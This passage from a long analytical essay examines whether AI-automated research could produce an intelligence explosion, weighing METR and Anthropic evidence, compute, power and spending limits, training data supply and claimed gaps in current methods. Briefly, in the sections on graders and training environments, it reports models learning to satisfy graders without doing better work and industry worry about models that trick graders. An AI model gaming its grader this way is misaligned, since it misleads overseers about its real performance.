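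By the same calculation, if AI only doubled researchers' productivity, the loop would be nearly nine times too weak. Naam's range corresponds to productivity gains of about 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold. That range was reasonable in September, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's conclusion that AI caused most of a doubling in overall progress. If METR is right, the gap is smaller than Naam thought, though there is still a gap. It would nearly close if the return to research were 2 instead of 1.

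In the Interconnects essay from March, Lambert argues that there is friction inside the loop because the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as the loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He writes that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

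The November evidence fits much of Lambert's argument. Most of the 45-fold increase in code doesn't lead to better models, METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and AI still can't do the most important research alone. But a loop that wastes most of each gain can still speed up progress if the gains are big enough. Lambert also expected progress to look roughly linear in hindsight, but on Anthropic's index, one straight line fits the scores up to October 2025 and a line almost twice as steep fits them afterwards.

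It is less clear whether friction will stop the pace from rising further. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind this finding as well.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages and asks what METR's results say about each:

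- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- **More labour leads to more research effort.** This looks somewhat stronger, since progress roughly doubled even though growth in compute did not speed up.
- **More effort leads to better AI.** This looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

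Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than he had thought, but he only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. This is because the results count against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour makes almost no difference, but provide much less evidence about bottlenecks that take effect later.

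The CES formula shows how little can be concluded from them. Cotra's estimates of a tenfold gain in labour and software improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast fit a ρ between 0 and −0.5. A ρ of −1, which would cap the pace at twice its old level, looks too pessimistic. But a ρ of −0.5 would cap it at four times the old level, and Anthropic could be more than halfway to that cap without seeing any sign of a bottleneck.

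### A one-time speed-up or a self-sustaining one

The research equation shows how a one-time speed-up would fade. Suppose research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, with a return of 1 and no duplicated work. AI then multiplies effort by 3.2, and that multiplier stays fixed. Software at first improves 3.2 times as fast as before, but the easy discoveries run out sooner, and after a year it improves only 1.3 times as fast as before the speed-up.

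Anthropic's scores have grown faster than before for a year, at a roughly steady rate. If AI is the cause, its contribution must have kept growing. That would be more than a one-time speed-up but less than a self-sustaining one, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips.

A one-time change that had little to do with AI's help may also have sped up progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. The simplest explanation might be that both companies learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough.

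This explanation fits the lower factor of 1.4 for all developers, and METR agrees that other causes mattered in late 2025. OpenAI's loss record counts somewhat against it, because pretraining at OpenAI sped up in 2026, long after the company's first reasoning models. But if gw is right about the backlog, that speed-up also had an ordinary cause. Anthropic redacted the evidence that persuaded METR that AI is now the main cause.

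A single jump could also explain part of the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the scores quite well. Mowshowitz notes that a jump with no later acceleration was a defensible interpretation of the public models, but that scores for Anthropic's internal models contradict it.

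More scores would help distinguish these accounts. To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compares several kinds of curve. Some are straight lines with a single break, while others, such as quadratic and exponential curves, keep getting steeper. A temporary boost should appear as a steep stretch that flattens again, and a lasting improvement in methods as one break between two straight lines. If AI's help is growing faster than research is getting harder, the curve should keep getting steeper.

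Even if the line keeps bending upwards, that wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, because growing budgets could also be the cause. To find out, companies would have to publish how much software efficiency each generation of models gained, along with the staff and compute that went into it. They could then work out whether progress would still have sped up with staff and compute held constant. METR saw some of these figures at Anthropic. A company could also test this directly by giving one research group a fixed number of staff and chips, updating only the AI models it uses, and recording whether each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

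## Chips, electricity and money

No leading AI company has yet had to do research with a fixed stock of chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, and once it slows, any further acceleration in AI progress will have to come mostly from software.

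### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

The usual baseline is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024. At the time, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. GPT-4 had probably taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, and on that trend the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29, ten thousand times as many. To find out whether such a run would be possible, Epoch AI estimated a ceiling for each input in three steps:

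1. Project the supply in 2030 from past growth and suppliers' plans.
2. Estimate how much of it one company could put into one training run.
3. Convert that amount into operations, allowing for better chips and a run of two to nine months.

The input with the lowest ceiling sets the limit.

| Limit | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power on one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
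| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Delays inside the run | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The limit in the last row arises because a training run updates the model many times in sequence, and each update takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Epoch AI also estimated a ceiling for data, but the high end of its range is more than 1,000 times the low end.

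The power a training run needs grows much more slowly than its compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower numerical precision to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

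The supply estimate is less certain. Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 GW of capacity in 2030 and that uses other than AI would need 60 GW of it. One company might then put 26% of the remaining 30 GW, or about 8 GW, into a single run. If the other uses needed 70 GW instead, this figure would fall by a third.

Epoch AI thought the tightest limits on chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The processors were less of a problem, since H100s would take up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, which makes them. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably run short first.

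### What has happened since

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. This is almost exactly what fourfold annual growth since GPT-4 would give. The largest data centre on the list, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion and has about 1.1 GW of power, so it reached the low end of the range projected for a single campus years early. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an extrapolation that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion.

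Chip supply has also kept up. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 590 million by January 2030. A company that had a fifth of these chips and trained on 80% of its share would be using about 94 million, close to the 100 million in Epoch AI's median projection.

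The chip trend is harder to reconcile with forecasts of electricity use. The 15 million H100 equivalents needed about 10 GW. Chips have become about 28% more energy-efficient each year, so 39 times as much computing in 2030 would take about 145 GW. The International Energy Agency, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026, expects all the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for three quarters of the increase. AI would therefore use about 44 GW more on average. Even if the new equipment ran at only half its capacity on average, that would be enough for about 90 GW of it, but the chip trend requires 135 GW. Either chip sales will grow more slowly, chips will become efficient faster, or the agency's projection is too low.

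The limits the agency describes suggest that growth will slow. It lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, much as Epoch AI did in 2024. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and not all will go ahead. Money alone can't fix this quickly. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but in 2024 new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically took ten.

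None of this rules out the training run Epoch AI considered. In a later study with the research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest individual training runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged the trend feasible, and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### When spending stops multiplying

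Growth in training compute is roughly the product of three factors:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in run length

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute per dollar doubles every two years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. The table shows what follows if training runs stay the same length and companies spend a constant share of their money on them.

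| Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Time to ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| none | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years |

The industry as a whole is near the second row. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, based on Fortune's October 2026 figures, which is a 1.8-fold increase. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to nearly $8 trillion, about a quarter of the current American economy.

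These four companies' own income no longer covers their capital spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at the four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Next Web reported in October that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and that, by Bloomberg's count, the five had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Companies can borrow for a while, but lenders will want to see revenue. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion in November. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so it may be able to meet these commitments, but only if revenue keeps growing fast.

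Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical lead times of one to two years for a cluster of about 100,000 chips and one to three years for a site of more than 1 GW. Meta's Hyperion site is likely to take four or five years. If each tenfold expansion takes longer to plan and build than the last, growth slows even when funding is available.

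The leading AI companies could postpone the slowdown by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so together they could use three to five times as much without any new chips being made, but they could make this gain only once. They would have to outbid all other buyers, and Sevilla (2026) argues in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for research.

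*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on a discussion forum, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase that takes six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25 years. This roughly matches the bottom row of the table, so the forecast in effect assumes that spending almost stops growing. It would be too pessimistic if AI earned enough to pay for continued expansion.

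### Why training runs may stop getting longer

Companies have also increased training compute by training for longer, but this source of growth may end sooner than the others. Frontier runs can now take three months or more. In 2025, Luke Emberson and Y. Edelman of Epoch AI predicted that runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

The reason is that a long run has to start early, with older chips and methods. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date, and the effective compute it can buy grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length T that ends on that date then achieves an amount proportional to

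T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, the best length is about six months. If software improves tenfold a year, it is under four months, and at a hundredfold it is about two. An intelligence explosion would therefore make long runs wasteful, while a slowdown in compute growth would make them somewhat longer.

The formula assumes that a company can't change chips or methods during a run, which is too strict, because developers can keep improving an existing model with further training. Run length still affects the power forecasts, since Epoch AI's example run for 2030 would need about 17 GW instead of 6 without the threefold increase in length that it assumed.

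### Small training runs and large budgets

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. If training compute had grown fourfold each year since GPT-4, the largest run would have used about 4 × 10^27 operations by December.

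Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites the post's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also concluded that, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

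The word "most" matters because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models learned partly from Mythos. If so, that model's total leaves out some of the compute it benefited from. The figure does include post-training, so omitting post-training can't be the reason it is so low.

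The small runs also account for little of the compute Anthropic uses. Judging by Llama 3.1's training, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million hours on an H100. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other training. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with small final runs if finding a good method takes far more compute than using it once.

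### What slower compute growth would do to progress

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60–80% of all AI progress. If growth in training compute, counted in doublings per year, fell to a quarter of its old rate while software kept improving as before, overall AI progress would continue at 70–85% of its old pace.

Software might not keep improving as fast as before, because experiments need chips too. Suppose researchers and compute matter equally and have grown equally fast, and growth in compute for experiments also drops to a quarter of its old rate. Research effort then grows only five-eighths as fast. In the research equation, software progress eventually slows by the same proportion, and AI progress as a whole falls to about half its old pace. Automated researchers could make up for the slower growth in compute if extra labour can replace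 it, but they run on chips as well. Better chips and software help with this. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold.

Some methods, like the transformer, also help more at larger scale, so new methods might bring smaller gains once training runs stop growing. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its methods from the year before would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods bring a 3.3-fold gain. If the company had used the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

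Davidson considers the effect small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. This argument works well for figures that companies calculate that way, but less well for estimates that span many years. Even in Davidson's one-year example, software goes through about 24% fewer doublings, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

### How far efficiency could rise

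Davidson and colleagues estimated that software could improve by 9 to 17 factors of ten. Five of those are the gap between a person's lifetime of learning and their guess about GPT-6. Kaplan's figures put a model trained with 10^26 operations only two factors of ten above a human lifetime. If such a model is about as capable as the GPT-6 that Davidson's group imagined, the estimate falls to 6 to 14 factors of ten.

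The comparison is loose. It treats each operation in a computer as equal to one in the brain and leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before any learning began. People also learn many skills from far fewer examples than models do, though models store far more facts than any person.

The rest of the estimate comes from improving on the brain, which is possible partly because the brain is "severely undertrained". According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a learner with a fixed amount of compute should balance the size of its network against the amount of training data. By that standard, the brain is much too large for one lifetime of experience, and a smaller brain that learned for longer would do better. James Tillman, on Forethought's podcast, doubts this because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.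 Researchers fitted these laws to language models, and the laws may not hold so far outside that range. A brain that small would also need enough useful data to keep learning for a million years.

Physics sets a firmer limit on hardware efficiency. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, a chip can do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude fewer. Davidson and colleagues note that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit.

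Current chip technology probably has room for only about a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Efficiency has improved by an average of 28% a year since 2010. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take more than 20 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take about 60. The rate of improvement therefore matters far more over the next decade than the physical limits do.

### How fast the hardware loops could turn

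AI could speed up chip design first, because a better design can often use existing factories. But each new design has to be manufactured, tested and installed before the chips can help design the next generation. If design takes 18 months and the other steps take nine, an AI system that designed chips instantly would make each round only three times as fast. Improvements that need a new manufacturing process take much longer, sometimes decades.

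Production of AI chips could grow quickly at first without new chip factories. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that if TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips, the compute available for training could rise about tenfold, provided that packaging and memory kept up. Further growth would need new factories, data centres and power stations, and each round of building would take years at today's construction speeds. Robots could shorten that time once they had been built.

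An explosion that took only months would therefore have to run on roughly the chips that existed when it began. If it stalled, the better AI it had produced could still speed up the hardware loops, and progress might accelerate again a few years later. Forethought's podcast points out that an explosion that needs new chips and factories would be easier to govern than one in software alone.

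## The supply of training data

More chips speed up pretraining only if there is enough text to train on. A fuller version of the scaling law shows why:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable settings in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a piece of text that averages about 0.8 English words. A, B, α and β are constants. If D stays fixed, a bigger network shrinks only the middle term, and the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

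Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and reaching a given loss with the least compute takes about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so if compute quadruples every year, the text has to double every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of text on the web at only 3% a year.

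### Forecasts of when the text runs out

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), revised in 2024. The first version estimated how many digitised books, scientific papers and public programs existed, then scaled up the other ingredients of leading models' training sets in proportion. This gave about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, growing 4–5% a year. Training sets were growing by more than 50% a year, so models would probably use up the stock before 2026 and almost certainly before 2027.

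In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the stock, which suggests that the estimate was too low. Epoch AI's web summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for revising it. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two to five times. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The median date for using up the stock moved to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

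At that point, a training run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Grok 4's run, the largest on Epoch AI's list, took a hundredth of that. If that run had been entirely pretraining, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 40 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the stock. If compute grew fourfold a year from there, training would still reach the limit in late 2028, but pretraining compute seems to have grown more slowly. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of making each model about a hundred times larger than the last. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less compute than Grok 4, so 2028 now looks early. Developers could still bring the date forward by training small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

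Finding more human text helps only briefly because demand grows so fast. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private posts and messages could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate users' privacy. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are ordering up to a million used books at a time. At 100,000 words each, a million books would add only about 0.04% to the stock, so the companies presumably want them for their quality. The shortage is worse in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content.

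### Getting more from the same text

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on fresh text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that the gains fall quickly after that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measured how much fresh text the repeats are worth in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, and found that the benefit of repetition levels off sooner in larger models.

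Their formula implies that endless repetition is worth about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but only half the original text for a model with 100 billion parameters. The second figure extrapolates far beyond any model they trained. If it is even roughly right, Epoch AI's forecast relied too heavily on repetition.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could be trained on only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary methods, repeating the text too many times made the model memorise it and predict new text less accurately. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to perform as well. If the gain holds at full scale, as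 they predict, it would cover a little over two years of yearly doubling in demand for text.

Developers can also keep enlarging the network without adding text. Epoch AI calculated that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would, before the gains levelled off. A shortage of text would therefore slow pretraining gradually.

### Text written by models

Models can easily write enough text. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Making that text useful for training is harder. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which reworded web pages made pretraining three to ten times as fast. In their own tests, paraphrases written by a small model helped very small models, but they project no benefit for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Paraphrases from a better model might change that result.

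Training on generated text can also cause "model collapse". The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on models trained on the output of earlier models. Over repeated rounds, rare cases disappeared and the output became blander. Sampling error helps explain this. If one text in a thousand mentions some fact, a random sample of a thousand texts will leave it out 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on, and such losses add up over generations.

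Model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose rare facts, is a weak reason to expect progress to stop. Companies can keep training on the human text they already have, so each generation of models can learn the rare facts again. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which mixing human and generated text reduced the problem. Model collapse does make new web pages less valuable as training data, since one in three now shows signs of AI generation, according to *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026).

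### Answers that a computer can check

Automatic checks can teach a model something new, while keeping old text only prevents decay. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program marks each attempt at a problem, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The amount of practice then depends on the supply of problems and compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours by playing against itself. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on such feedback and on synthetic data.

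Mathematics suits this method especially well, because a program can verify every step of a formal proof. Tests of code are less reliable, since bad code can pass them and the tests can be wrong. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. AI research falls somewhere in between, because an agent can quickly see whether a change speeds up a small training run, but not whether it will help a frontier model.

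In biology, the check may be an experiment that takes weeks and gives a noisy result. If a learner needs 100 rounds of trial and correction, each building on the last, the checks take less than two hours in total at a minute each, but more than eight years at a month each. Running experiments side by side gives more information per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. Management decisions are even harder to check, because a strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun the same company with a different decision.

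Much office work has no objective test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how AI companies pay professionals to write detailed standards for a good financial analysis or advertisement. A grader can then score a model's work against those standards. These scores make it possible to use reinforcement learning for many more jobs, but the model may learn to satisfy the standards without doing better work. The standards may also fail to reward an answer better than anything the professionals had in mind.

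### The market in training environments

A training environment gives a model a simulated workplace to practise in, such as a copy of an accounting program with tasks and a grader. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry. They found rapid growth in environments for office work and widespread worry about models that trick the grader. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

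Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce and grade training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) reports that about 91% of this revenue came from companies building AI models and that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In China, according to 虎嗅, a record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a full record of a work task can cost about 10,000 yuan.

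These prices suggest that expert work is now the scarce input. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, gives the example of environments that train models to resist attacks. Building them requires specialists who know how to attack models, and there are few good ones to hire. He warns that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

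Still, AI companies spend far more on compute than on data. Transformer puts their outside spending on data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. In 2024 Epoch AI expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck, and it has not done so. The comparison leaves out the data that companies make themselves, which by some guesses takes about 20% of their compute.

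### Davidson's argument

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Davidson accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. Once AI has taken over the research, though, better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, so the feedback loop doesn't need an ever-larger supply.

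Davidson expects two slowdowns. The first comes when training data reaches the level of the best human experts. Below that level, developers can improve the data by selecting good examples or paying experts for better ones, but above it AI has to create the better examples itself. The second comes when new methods replace the ones AI was trained on. AI has learned about the transformer from millions of articles and programs, but no such material will exist for a newly invented replacement. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods and fall behind them again on methods it has just invented.

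Davidson thinks neither problem gets much worse from one step to the next. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same. At an r of 1.4, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by a third with every doubling would cancel the acceleration. The value of r is also uncertain, because researchers estimated it from years when developers could draw on human writing and expertise. If half of the measured progress came from these sources and AI couldn't replace them, r would fall to 0.7.

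Davidson accepts this kind of calculation for algorithms that work better at larger scale, and thinks such algorithms could plausibly block an explosion. Treating the loss of human data as a one-time slowdown makes sense only if extra effort improves AI-made data as quickly as it improved human-made data. Davidson offers one reason to think the effect is small, which is that data in many fields has already come close to expert level, perhaps without slowing progress.

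### From AI research to other work

The opposing view is that AI might become excellent at AI research and still be poor at most other jobs. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most work leaves no record to practise on. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but its articles about negotiation are mostly commentary. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help if there are none. Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice inside a data centre, because it would have to know in advance how customers and competitors would behave, and without that knowledge it might only get better at its own tests.

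Davidson replies that a learning method transfers well to new tasks even though the networks it trains transfer badly. AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. An intelligence explosion could produce a method that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs, and companies could collect those examples quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

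AlphaZero is weak evidence that a method that works in one field will work in others, because chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner. The transformer is a better example. It spread from text to images and sound, but still needed a lot of data in each field. In a more direct test, the best training method from Anthropic's automated safety researchers worked much better on new data in mathematics than in programming.

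The 300 years of experience also come from recordings that each last only four months. Four months may be long enough for bookkeeping, where many mistakes show up within weeks, but not for decisions that take five years to play out. Recording more people doesn't solve this, but old company records might, if companies agreed to share them. Davidson expects many to share them for a high price or exclusive use of the resulting AI, but admits some may refuse.

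Reed's argument also has a gap. New employees often start with no practice at a job and learn it while working. An AI system that learned equally well could learn a job this way, and its developer could then copy it thousands of times. Developers would still have to put AI to work outside the data centre, as Reed says, but perhaps only briefly in each job. Reed expects collecting and learning to use such data to add years, while Davidson expects it to take months.

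Davidson suggests a way to test this before any intelligence explosion. Researchers could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics problems, then measure how many examples it needs to master specialised accounting software or an unfamiliar video game.

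## Claimed conceptual limits of current methods

Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to produce a method that learns a job from as few examples as a person needs. Some prominent AI researchers think that current methods can't get there, however much compute and data companies add, because a basic idea is missing. They disagree about which one. Five proposed gaps come up most often:

| Gap | What critics think is missing | Who stresses it |
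|---|---|---|
| Few-example learning | The human ability to pick up a new skill from little data | François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever |
| World models | An internal model that predicts what will happen after an action | Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton |
| Continual learning | A way to keep learning from experience after release | Sutton, Andrej Karpathy |
| Reliability | The ability to finish long tasks without an uncorrected mistake | LeCun, Gary Marcus |
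| Research judgement | A sense of which questions and ideas are worth pursuing | Sutskever, Nathan Lambert |

Sutton and LeCun have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Their experience gives their views weight, though Sutton and Sutskever have also founded companies that are betting that current methods lack a necessary idea. The best way to judge such a claim is to check whether current methods have failed at the tasks it would have implied they can't do.

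### Learning from few examples

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation behind the tests, described its competition as a way to find out whether artificial general intelligence needs new ideas. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was 24% in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize concluded that new ideas were still needed.

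A year later the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The conclusion was too vague for this result to test, because it didn't specify what counts as a new idea. The 2026 entries made progress through symbolic reasoning and by adapting to each puzzle during the test. If those are new ideas, ARC Prize was right, but then almost any progress would have proved it right. ARC Prize was wrong if it meant that neural networks needed a replacement.

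Mithil Vakde raises a different objection, that scores like these are a poor measure of how much data a language model needs, because the model has already trained on a vast amount of text before it sees its first puzzle. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the first version of the test but only 7% on the second. Faisal reports that by December a small model trained from scratch had reached 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. So models are also getting better at learning from little data, unless artificial practice puzzles account for the gain.

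Current models still learn from data far less efficiently than people do. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 1.6 million years to hear as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours.

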